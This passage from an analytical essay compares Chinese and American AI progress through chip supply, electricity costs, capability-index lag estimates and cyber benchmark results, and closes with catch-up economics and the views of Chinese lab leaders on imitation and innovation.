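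The argument for accepting this drawback is that Huawei needs demanding customers. Epoch AI explains that American labs push Nvidia's chips to their limits, find faults and help Nvidia improve the chips. Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei, and may be more willing to share details of their models because they already publish so much. But Epoch AI thinks this process has barely begun, and Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

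There are signs of progress since R2. According to the minutes, DeepSeek uses its own programming language, TileLang, to adapt its models to Ascend chips, losing only 1–2% of performance. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the DeepSeek-V4 models on a Huawei SuperPOD. In December 2026, TechNode reported that DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

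Pre-training a large model from scratch is a harder test. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Even if each chip were half as fast as an H100 and ran at 30% of its peak, the cluster could do the computation for Kimi K2's pre-training in about five days. The difficulty is keeping 50,000 chips working together without constant failures.

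DeepSeek reportedly plans to put 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Hart. They would provide about 80,000 H100e, roughly four times the compute Liang described in May, and take up half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The plan therefore depends on Huawei's production as much as on DeepSeek's money. Huawei has already postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home, according to Shilov (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026).

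### How far does cheap electricity go?

*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap with the US. More electricity lets Chinese companies use less efficient chips in larger numbers and build data centres quickly. Everlyn and colleagues describe 100-megawatt data centres built in 12 months.

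Cheap electricity is a small subsidy, though, compared with the cost of the chips. Horinger's computers draw about 170 megawatts, or about 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours in a full year. At an assumed five US cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $75 million. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the site at $6.4 billion, or nearly $1.3 billion a year over five years. A province that halved the electricity bill would therefore cut the yearly cost by about 3%. Power could matter much more if American companies began to run short of it, because they cannot buy grid connections that have not been built.

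### Will the gap close by 2030?

Epoch AI thinks policy is unlikely to supply much more computing power. Without foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output could reach the equivalent of about one million Nvidia H100 chips in 2028, little more than in 2026, while Nvidia's approaches 100 million. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese factories that year, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

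Chinese memory production should grow quickly after that. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese factories start two million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and devote 30% of them to HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Its main limit by then would be its weaker processors rather than memory.

The Council on Foreign Relations goes further, saying that even if Huawei's production rose a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's. This is much too strong by Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a rise of about 26 times would match Nvidia's 2026 output. The official target is ambitious but leads to the same conclusion as Epoch AI's forecast. Hart reports that the industry ministry wants 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030, where an exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per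 second. If officials count in 16-bit arithmetic, as they have before, that is about 10 million H100e for the whole country, less than half of what Nvidia will make in 2026 alone.

The gap may be narrower than the comparison between Huawei and Nvidia suggests. The comparison leaves out Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba, which also design AI chips, though they compete with Huawei for the same memory. Huawei also reaches 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028, instead of 1%, when output is measured by how fast the chips can read memory. And not all of Nvidia's chips go to American labs. But the comparison also omits the chips that Google and other American companies design for themselves, and counting those would widen the gap.

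Huawei's larger hope is LogicFolding, its technique for stacking layers of processor circuits to get around SMIC's limits. Huawei reports that stacking fit 54% more transistors into the same area of a 2026 phone chip. China can still import most of the machines that bond the layers. But heat is a much bigger problem in AI chips, which draw hundreds of watts, than in phone chips, which draw perhaps 10. Huawei's first Ascend AI chip with stacked circuits is due only in 2030, while Nvidia's stacked chips are due in 2028 on a more advanced process.

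The compute gap between China and the United States could more plausibly narrow in the 2030s. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 forum post, says China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, because by then it might have its own advanced lithography machines while American companies run short of electricity. Epoch AI expects little narrowing in the next two or three years and is unsure about the longer run, which it says depends on export controls, how easily Chinese labs can smuggle and rent chips, and how much China decides to spend.

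## How far behind are the best Chinese models?

Despite their shortage of compute, Chinese labs trail the leading American ones by months rather than years, though estimates of the gap vary widely. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Shen reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that it had cut the gap to "a matter of weeks". Epoch AI's scores put K3 about five months behind. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek had reportedly told investors in May that the gap was 12 to 18 months. Much of the disagreement arises because people test different skills, and because some measure the time since an American lab released a comparable model while others estimate how long a Chinese lab will take to match the newest one.

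### One score from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each AI model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. In its simplest form, the predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

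A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 155 should score 73% and a model at 160 should score 88%. Software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known results. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 fixes the scale.

scaling01 prefers this index to a simple average because it allows for missing results and for how hard each test is, and it relies less on weights that somebody chose by hand. Its drawback is that one number hides differences between skills. A model can be level with the frontier in web design and far behind in mathematics, and the index will place it somewhere in between.

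According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Earlier models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year.

### Counting back from Kimi K3

The backward-looking lag is the time since the frontier stood where the follower stands now. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 162.5 points and Kimi K3 has 157.3. At 14 points a year, the difference of 5.2 points is worth

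5.2 / 14 = 0.37 years, or about 4.4 months

Release dates give a similar lag. No American model has exactly K3's score, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scores slightly higher, and its GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scores slightly lower. K3 came out on 16 July, so it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier reached K3's score around 10 February, which makes the lag 5.1 months.

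These figures are less precise than they look. The 90% range for K3's score is 154.7 to 159.7, levels the trend line passed about seven and three months before K3's release. Just after the launch, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from the few results then available, which placed K3 between the same two OpenAI models and about five months behind. When scaling01 fitted separate trend lines to American and Chinese models, the lag was six months.

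### Counting forward to Claude Mythos Preview

The forward-looking lag is the time a follower needs to reach today's frontier, so it requires a forecast. scaling01 chose Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, as the target. The model had no official ECI score, so scaling01 estimated one of about 161 by converting a figure from Anthropic's own version of the index. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the Mythos launch. The 90% range is from just under 9 months to just over 14.

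Mythos Preview was about 1.5 points above the American trend when it came out, which lengthens the forecast. The forecast is shorter if it extends the trend of a single fast-moving company, with Moonshot and Zhipu each needing a little under nine months. Moonshot's trend reaches 161 in late December 2026, so this forecast can soon be tested.

The lag is a backward-looking measure, though people often quote it as a forecast. "Five months behind" in July 2026 meant that K3 resembled the best model of February, not that a Chinese lab would match Fable 5 by November.

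### How the lag has changed

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. That analysis used data up to the end of 2025. The closest later analysis, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), compares open-weight models with closed ones. It found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in an October 2025 study.

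That is only a rough substitute for a comparison between countries. The three strongest open-weight models in April 2026 were all Chinese, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but the comparison leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. The gap in months also depends on how points are converted. Epoch AI reports that the open models were 8 points behind on average, which at 14 points a year would be nearly seven months, not four.

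Epoch AI's September data allow a more direct comparison. The table lists models that were the best Chinese ones at release and the month in which the American trend line passed each one's score.

| Model | Released | ECI | When the trend passed this score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | November 2024 | 2 months |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | March 2025 | 4 months |
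| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | April 2025 | 6 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | June 2025 | 7 months |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | August 2025 | 7 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | November 2025 | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | February 2026 | 5 months |

The lag grew throughout 2025, which fits the remark by Zhipu's Tang Jie that the gap might be widening, and then shrank between April and July 2026. R1's lag is two months, even though it was released four months after o1 was announced, because it scored higher than the early version of o1 that OpenAI released first. Each entry could be wrong by a couple of months, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single row.

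The table shows the lag on the day of release, when it is smallest. The lag then grows by a month every month until the lab releases another strong model. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and a new version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro followed K3 in August with 156.4 and 155.2 points. They showed that K3 was not a fluke, but neither beat it, so by mid-August the lag was back to six months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and, using its own methods, estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The method used for the table gives nine months for the same model, which was slightly weaker than Moonshot's best at the time.

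The "American frontier" in these comparisons mostly means OpenAI and Anthropic. In Epoch AI's September data, only their models are clearly ahead of K3, which is level with the best models from Google, xAI and Meta.

### Tests that make the gap look small

K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 calculates that this put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, or about three months using fitted trend lines. Tests of agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the index, and labs can train for such tasks directly. The index also does not account for how difficult each test is. scaling01 considers it a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general ability.

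The gap looks smaller still in Arena's blind votes. Stanford's 2026 AI Index compared the best American and Chinese models by their Arena ratings and found a difference of 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). That percentage has little meaning because Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, where only the difference in points matters. If the top model has 1,500 points, 2.7% is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the top model's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave those odds unchanged but cut the difference to 1.6%.

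Arena results also depend on the questions people ask. If both models answer an ordinary question well, people vote based on style and clarity. The main evidence in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) is that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test of front-end coding (building what a user sees on a web page). Fable 5 was then five weeks old and GPT-5.6 Sol one week old, so Moonshot had caught up in that skill.

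Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the usual estimate that Chinese models are six to eight months behind U.S. ones, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Moonshot's published figures are weak evidence for that. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested computer vision or agents, and scaling01 found none on cyberattacks or very long texts and no serious test of mathematics.

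Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, also expresses the gap as a percentage. The gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how fast the scores rise. On any test with a maximum of 100%, the gap also shrinks as both sides approach the top. For example, a model that scores 90% is only about 3% behind one that scores 93%, but it makes over 40% more mistakes.

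### Tests that make the gap look large

A week after K3's launch, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which used two exercises to test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 on none.

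The other exercise is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models succeeded in six and seven.

Both exercises reward finishing a long chain of dependent steps, so a small difference in reliability at each step can cause a large difference in how often models finish. If one model completes each of 32 steps 99% of the time and another 95% of the time, the first will finish 72% of its attempts and the second 19%. Arena's voters, by contrast, judge one web page at a time.

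The testers described their findings as preliminary. They ran only a few tests on K3, and they switched off the American companies' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. K3 had no effective safeguards to switch off, since it attempted every kind of attack they asked for. The exercises also include no active defenders.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness. That is plausible, because public versions of American models have safeguards against this kind of request, so a lab that trains on their answers would collect few working attacks. But nobody has tested this explanation, and a lack of training on such tasks would produce the same weakness.

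A large difference in scores does not always mean a long delay. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched American models from four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models from most of 2025 had been six to ten months behind. The delay in cyber skills was therefore shrinking, and was about as long as the delay on the general index. The scores looked so far apart because frontier scores jumped in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains the institute had ever seen.

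The security company Irregular reports a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At the end of 2025, every model it had evaluated scored zero on its CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks. Closed American models solved their first tasks early in 2026, and K3 did so a few months later.

The lag is longer in mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems, most of them unpublished, so labs cannot easily train models on them. K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, and Aigazine reported that Chinese open-weight models lag by about seven months on the benchmark. The gap is also wider on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, than on everyday tasks. In April, the three best open-weight models scored 34% to 36% on the exam and GPT-5.5 scored 44%, according to Artificial Analysis. Much of the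 exam tests specialised knowledge, which favours larger models.

### Tuning, release dates and cost

Chinese labs' strength on popular tests could partly reflect training for those tests. scaling01 notes that since the autumn of 2025 the leading Chinese labs have improved faster on the Artificial Analysis index than American labs, despite having less compute. Training for visible benchmarks would explain this, but so would distillation or the fact that following is easier than leading. The comparison also uses only the two fastest Chinese companies. American labs tune their models to benchmarks too. The strongest sign that Chinese labs do so more is that K3 does much worse on FrontierMath and ExploitBench than on the tests Moonshot chose to publish. But those two benchmarks also test different skills, so the gap can't be used to determine how much tuning there was.

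Comparing release dates understates the American lead. The forecast of 11 months becomes more than 12 when counted from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff could already use a version of Mythos Preview. scaling01 also estimates that longer safety testing in American labs could add about a month to the true gap. American companies have kept some of their strongest models for selected customers, and tests of public models miss those. Chinese labs presumably hold finished models for a while too, but outsiders don't know for how long.

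Comparing costs can make the Chinese models look either further behind or closer. scaling01 infers from remarks by the head of the coding company Cursor that Claude Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, which would mean Moonshot needed a model nearly twice as large to beat it. But Chinese models can be cheap to use. In UK AISI's tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.28. A customer with a fixed budget might therefore get more work done with the weaker model.

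### The position in December 2026

Epoch AI's September data stop in mid-August, before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and the autumn releases from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. If American progress continued at the rate of Epoch's trend line, the frontier would be at about 169 points in early December. A Chinese model would need about 163, slightly more than Fable 5 scored, to be only five months behind. If no Chinese lab had improved on K3, the lag would be almost ten months. The actual lag is probably between five and ten months, because Chinese labs have released several newer models.

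The most favourable evidence for Chinese models is Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% figure. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, quoted in China Daily, puts the gap at two to three months, or about one generation of models. Developers are also choosing Chinese models. V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter in the month to early October, though its low price is a large part of the reason.

American models lead on harder tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3's 32% is now much further from the top score than it was in July. Later Kimi models may not show whether Moonshot could close that gap, because Moonshot deliberately limited their cyber skills in October.

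Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of AI agents on professional tax work, includes newer models from both countries. An attempt passes only if the work meets 95% of a detailed list of requirements.

| Model | Developer | Attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 9.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 4.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 3.2% |
| Hy4 Preview | Tencent | 1.6% |
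| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 1.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Zhipu | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 0% |

The strict pass mark exaggerates the differences between models. Suppose a job has 20 requirements and a model can miss one and still pass. A model that meets each requirement 95% of the time would pass 74% of jobs, while one that meets each 85% of the time would pass only 18%. The Chinese models pass so few jobs that their ranking against each other means little. But they all score below the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the test is too new for anyone to have practised on it for long.

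Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* makes China look even further behind, but the comparison is unfair because V4 Flash is DeepSeek's small, cheap model and came out in July. Astra scores 53 points on the latest version of the Artificial Analysis index, and V4 Flash scores 35.

New American rules may increase the lag. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects to take 12 months or more between releases if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A lab's latest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months and six months old if it releases one every year, so the change alone would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall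 behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a lag of up to nine months.

On broad measures, the lag shrank from about seven months at the start of 2026 to about five when K3 came out. It has probably grown since then, because American labs have released a stronger generation of models that no Chinese lab matches on the tests that best separate strong models. A reasonable estimate for December is six to nine months in general ability, with a much shorter lag in web design and everyday coding and a longer one in the hardest mathematics and cyberattacks.

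## Can a follower keep up when progress depends on new ideas?

Economists have long studied followers, mostly by asking how poorer countries catch up with richer ones. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, argued that a country that industrialises late develops in a different way and at a different speed from the leaders because it starts from behind. Later economists use the term "advantage of backwardness" for the large improvements a country far behind the best technology can make by adopting in one step what others took decades to work out. As the country gets closer to the leaders, it has less left to copy and has to find more of its improvements itself. Chinese AI developers, perhaps six to nine months behind, are close enough for this change to matter.

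### What imitation costs

Copying saves money and time, but less than one might expect. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, collected data from firms on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery that rivals could legally imitate. On average, the imitator spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long, counting everything from research to building the factory and starting sales. Rivals imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years, so patents gave limited protection.

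Suppose a leader takes a year to develop each new product, and a follower starts work on its own version the day each one is released. If the follower needs 70% of the leader's development time, which is Mansfield's average, it launches 8.4 months later, when the leader is 3.6 months from its next product. The follower stays 8.4 months behind as long as both keep this pace. DeepSeek was quicker with R1, which it released a little over four months after OpenAI announced o1. Four months is 70% of about six, so if OpenAI worked on o1 for longer than six months, o1 took less time to copy, relative to its development time, than Mansfield's average product.

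The two-thirds cost figure is harder to reconcile with the position of Chinese labs, because a lab with a tenth of the leader's budget could copy everything the leader did only if copying cost no more than a tenth as much. AI may well be cheaper to copy than a chemical, since more of the leader's spending goes on experiments, some of which a follower can skip. But followers still spend heavily on experiments, which limits the saving, and nobody has measured the cost ratio for AI.

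### An equation for catching up

Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2006), in *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth*, set out a theory of how economies move from copying to inventing. Attar (2018), in *Innovation, Imitation, and the Nature of Economic Growth*, reduces it to two equations, which combine into one:

*a*(*t*) = (η + γ × *a*(*t* − 1)) / (1 + *g*)

Here *a*(*t*) is the follower's technology level in period *t* as a share of the frontier, which in this theory means the best technology in the world. The follower gains η by copying from the frontier and carries forward its earlier level multiplied by γ, which rises as it innovates more for itself. The frontier grows by *g* each period, so the follower's share shrinks unless it improves too.

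Take η = 0.3, γ = 0.75 and *g* = 0.1, and start the follower at half the frontier's level. After one period it is at (0.3 + 0.375) / 1.1, or 61%. It then reaches 69% and 74%, with smaller gains each time, and settles at

η / (1 + *g* − γ) = 0.3 / 0.35 = 86%

The table shows how the result changes with each number. The last column gives the gap in time, as the number of periods since the frontier was at the follower's current level. The values are illustrative, not estimates for AI.

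| Case | η | γ | *g* | Follower settles at | Periods behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 86% | 1.6 |
| Copying gets harder | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 57% | 5.9 |
| The frontier moves faster | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 67% | 2.2 |
| The follower innovates more | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 100% | 0 |

A follower that can copy less has to invent more to keep its position. If η falls from 0.3 to 0.2, γ has to rise from 0.75 to about 0.87 to keep the follower at 86%. If the follower could copy nothing, γ would have to be 1.1, which means improving at the leader's pace entirely by its own efforts.

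Once the gap has settled, the follower grows exactly as fast as the frontier. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, reach the same result with a more detailed theory. A country growing more slowly than the frontier falls further behind until copying becomes easier and its growth picks up, while a country growing faster runs short of things to copy and slows down. A steady gap can therefore last indefinitely. That fits the record of Chinese models, which have mostly stayed between two and eight months behind, though a steady gap in compute would produce the same pattern.

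Copying can also bring a country much closer to the productivity frontier. Attar estimated how much 85 countries innovated and imitated from 1960 to 2000, with the United States as the frontier. Among the countries that gained most on American productivity, some innovated a lot and imitated little, while others imitated a lot and innovated little.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation treats copying and innovating as separate abilities, but research makes a lab better at copying. For example, DeepSeek's earlier work on GRPO helped it follow o1 quickly. Economists call the ability to use other people's ideas absorptive capacity. A lab that gave up research to save money would probably lower its η as well as its γ.

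The equation also treats the frontier's growth rate, *g*, as fixed from outside, so the follower cannot speed it up. In AI, the leader can read the follower's papers, so *g* depends partly on the follower. The equation also uses a single number for "level", so it cannot describe a change of direction. Acemoglu and colleagues mention theories of leapfrogging, in which laggards jump ahead because they can adopt a new technology more quickly, but in this equation, with the starting values, the follower approaches 86% and never passes it.

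The theory describes whole economies over decades, but an AI lab's position can change within a few months. So the theory is more useful for showing which factors matter than for making numerical predictions.

### When policies for copying get in the way

In the equation, copying (η) adds to the follower's level in full, while the follower's own innovation (γ) counts in proportion to the level it has reached. An extra unit of γ is worth less than a third as much as an extra unit of η when the follower is at 30% of the frontier, and almost as much at 86%. A government that has to choose should therefore favour copying at first and put more weight on innovation later.

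Copying and innovation need different institutions. Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti argue that choosing the right managers and firms matters more for innovation than for adopting existing technology. Investment subsidies and limits on competition can help a country that is far behind, because established firms invest heavily. Near the frontier, the same policies protect firms that better ones should replace, and the country can stop catching up. An earlier version of the work, *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (2002), adds that firms that profit from the old policies can bribe politicians to keep them.

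*Appropriate Growth Policy* (Aghion and Howitt, 2005) gives Europe as the example. In the 1970s European labour productivity grew by an average of 3.5% a year, compared with 1.4% in the United States. Europe then stopped catching up before it had closed the gap, which Aghion and Howitt blame on institutions that had suited copying. When information technology sped up American growth in the 1990s, Europe was badly placed to benefit and fell back. In the equation, *g* had risen while γ had not. Aghion and Howitt recommend that countries near the frontier make it easier for firms to enter and leave the market and spend more on higher education.

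By that standard, Chinese AI policy looks better than one might expect. Dozens of companies have entered the field, many have failed, and public universities supply plenty of researchers. The financing looks worse, because redemption clauses and local officials' short terms give founders a reason to choose proven projects. DeepSeek escaped this pressure in its early years because its founder's hedge fund fully funded it.

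Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips could be an example of the political problem. They help Chinese chipmakers, which the state has backed for years, but deprive AI labs of some of the compute they need for research. The chipmakers did not necessarily obtain the policy by lobbying, since the government has its own reasons for wanting a domestic chip industry.

Some evidence suggests that research spending in the wider Chinese economy is misdirected. In *From Imitation to Innovation*, König, Song and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of firms choosing between innovating and imitating to Chinese data from 2007 to 2012, and found that misdirected research spending had a large effect on productivity growth. In König, Lorenz and Zilibotti's account, firms near the frontier do their own research because they have less to imitate, while those further away copy. The Chinese data predate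 large language models, so they are limited evidence about today's AI labs.

### Liang Wenfeng on originality and imitation

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made a similar argument in July 2024, before the company was famous. He was speaking to Waves, an offshoot of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, in an interview that ChinaTalk translated as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. Liang said that people often described Chinese AI as one or two years behind, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". Unless that changed, he said, China would always be a follower. Chinese companies had spent thirty years waiting at home for better hardware and software to arrive every 18 months, he said, and now expected larger AI models to arrive the same way.

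Waves described the business case for following. A new generation of models appears every few months, so a company can let others develop the models and concentrate on applications. A company that tries to design a new architecture has no one to follow and must pay for its own failures. Liang agreed that copying the design of Meta's Llama made sense for a company that wanted to launch products quickly. His own goal was AGI, and he thought Llama's design was two generations behind the best in training efficiency and running costs.

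He also roughly estimated that the best Chinese labs might need four times as much compute as the world's best to get the same result. They might need twice as much because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less effectively. This efficiency gap makes a chip shortage worse, but research can close it without more chips.

Liang thought China lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people for innovation. He did not think it was short of capital, since ByteDance and Tencent earned large profits. His example was DeepSeek's latent attention. A young researcher had the idea after studying how the attention mechanism had developed, and a team then spent months getting it to work. An AI researcher told Waves that most companies would have stopped such a project at the planning stage. DeepSeek let its staff use the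 training cluster without asking for approval, and put more resources behind an idea once it showed promise.

Events have supported part of this. DeepSeek later produced several more architectural ideas that other labs adopted, which suggests that its way of organising research worked. But R1, the model that made it famous, followed OpenAI. Liang's view of money also seems to have changed. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. By May 2026, according to unconfirmed minutes of his meeting with investors, money was a constraint too.

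### The AGI-Next panel

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held the AGI-Next conference in Beijing. Li Guangmi, who moderated its panel, asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. ChinaTalk published an abridged English translation, and Geopolitechs published another, *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026).

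Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought China's chance of keeping up was quite high, because Chinese teams had repeatedly reproduced foreign discoveries and then improved on them, as Chinese companies had in manufacturing and electric cars. He saw obstacles in chipmaking equipment, software for Chinese chips, and business customers who pay too little, but he thought the most important question was whether China had enough people willing to take very risky bets. He said Chinese researchers preferred safer problems, partly because of the business environment and partly because they had started later. Chinese labs began this kind of work in 2023, a year after OpenAI, so some of the difference might disappear with time.

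Yao also said that Chinese labs pay too much attention to leaderboards. Leaderboards measure skills that are already defined, so a lab focused on its ranking is unlikely to discover new ones. He made an exception for DeepSeek, which he said cared more about what was right and what felt good to use. When Li asked which company was most likely to lead a new approach by 2027, Yao chose OpenAI, according to Geopolitechs. His optimism therefore seems to rest more on China's skill at improving known methods than on its chances of inventing new ones.

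Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team put the chance at 20% and called that very optimistic. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported his estimate as less than 20%, but both transcripts give 20%. He estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much compute as China. He said OpenAI and others put a great deal of their compute into next-generation research, while his team used most of its compute just to meet delivery commitments.

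Lin did see some advantages in having few chips. A lab with plenty of chips wastes some of them, while a lab with few has to design its algorithms and computing systems together. He regretted a missed chance in 2021, when Alibaba's chip team asked him whether models would still be transformers in three years, about the time it takes to develop a new chip. He did not dare to make a prediction, but models were still transformers three years later. He wondered whether the next generation of models and chips could be designed together.

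Tang Jie of Zhipu warned of a widening gap because most American models are closed, so the success of Chinese open models could reassure people in China without showing how far behind they really are. He still expected a new approach to appear in 2026 and hoped Zhipu would find it. He said scaling was still bringing gains, but questioned whether a small improvement justified spending one or two billion dollars. He proposed judging research by "intelligence efficiency", the gain in ability for each unit of investment. If Tang is right that scaling is becoming poor value, new ideas will matter more and chip shortages somewhat less.

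These speakers were not neutral, since Lin and Tang run projects that need compute and Li ended the panel by calling for more compute and capital. They also spoke six months before Kimi K3, so they did not know that the gap would narrow again by the summer. But Lin's complaint about delivery is more believable because it is specific and goes against his employer's interest in appearing strong.

### Do proven ideas spread quickly?

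Yao's claim that Chinese teams can work out a proven method within months is well supported, most clearly by R1. Liang agreed in 2024 that even OpenAI's closed approach could not stop others from catching up. He said that there are no secrets in technology, but that replication takes time and money.

How long a follower takes to catch up depends on the idea. Coding agents need far more elaborate training material than mathematics does, and Chinese labs took about twice as long to match them as they had taken to match o1.

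The first months after a new idea may be the easiest time to follow. R1 was only about two months behind the American trend line at release, while the best Chinese model of early 2026 was seven months behind. One likely reason is that early reinforcement learning needed little compute, as the R1 runs showed, and American labs' larger supply of chips mattered more as they scaled the method up. This is a single episode, and better American data or longer training runs could also explain part of the widening gap.

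### Do new ideas need compute?

People often treat scale and ideas as alternatives, as if a lab short of chips could make up for the shortage with better ideas. Liang came close to this view when he said that more investment does not necessarily produce more innovation, or big companies would monopolize it. Research outside AI gives him some support. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Akcigit and Kerr's finding that smaller firms produce more than their share of major breakthroughs, while larger firms lean towards small improvements.

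Coming up with an idea can take little compute. The researcher who thought of latent attention needed papers and time more than chips. Finding out whether an idea works takes much more compute, because some faults appear only in large models or long runs. For example, Muon's advantage faded in longer runs, and Moonshot had to correct this. A lab with only enough compute for small tests would have missed the problem, or might have given up on the method after one large run failed.

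Better methods also multiply the effect of compute. If a method doubles the results from the same compute, a lab with 20,000 chips gains the equivalent of 20,000 more and a lab with 200,000 gains the equivalent of 200,000 more, so the ratio between them stays at ten to one. The smaller lab gains ground only if the method helps it more than it helps the larger lab, or if it can keep the method to itself.

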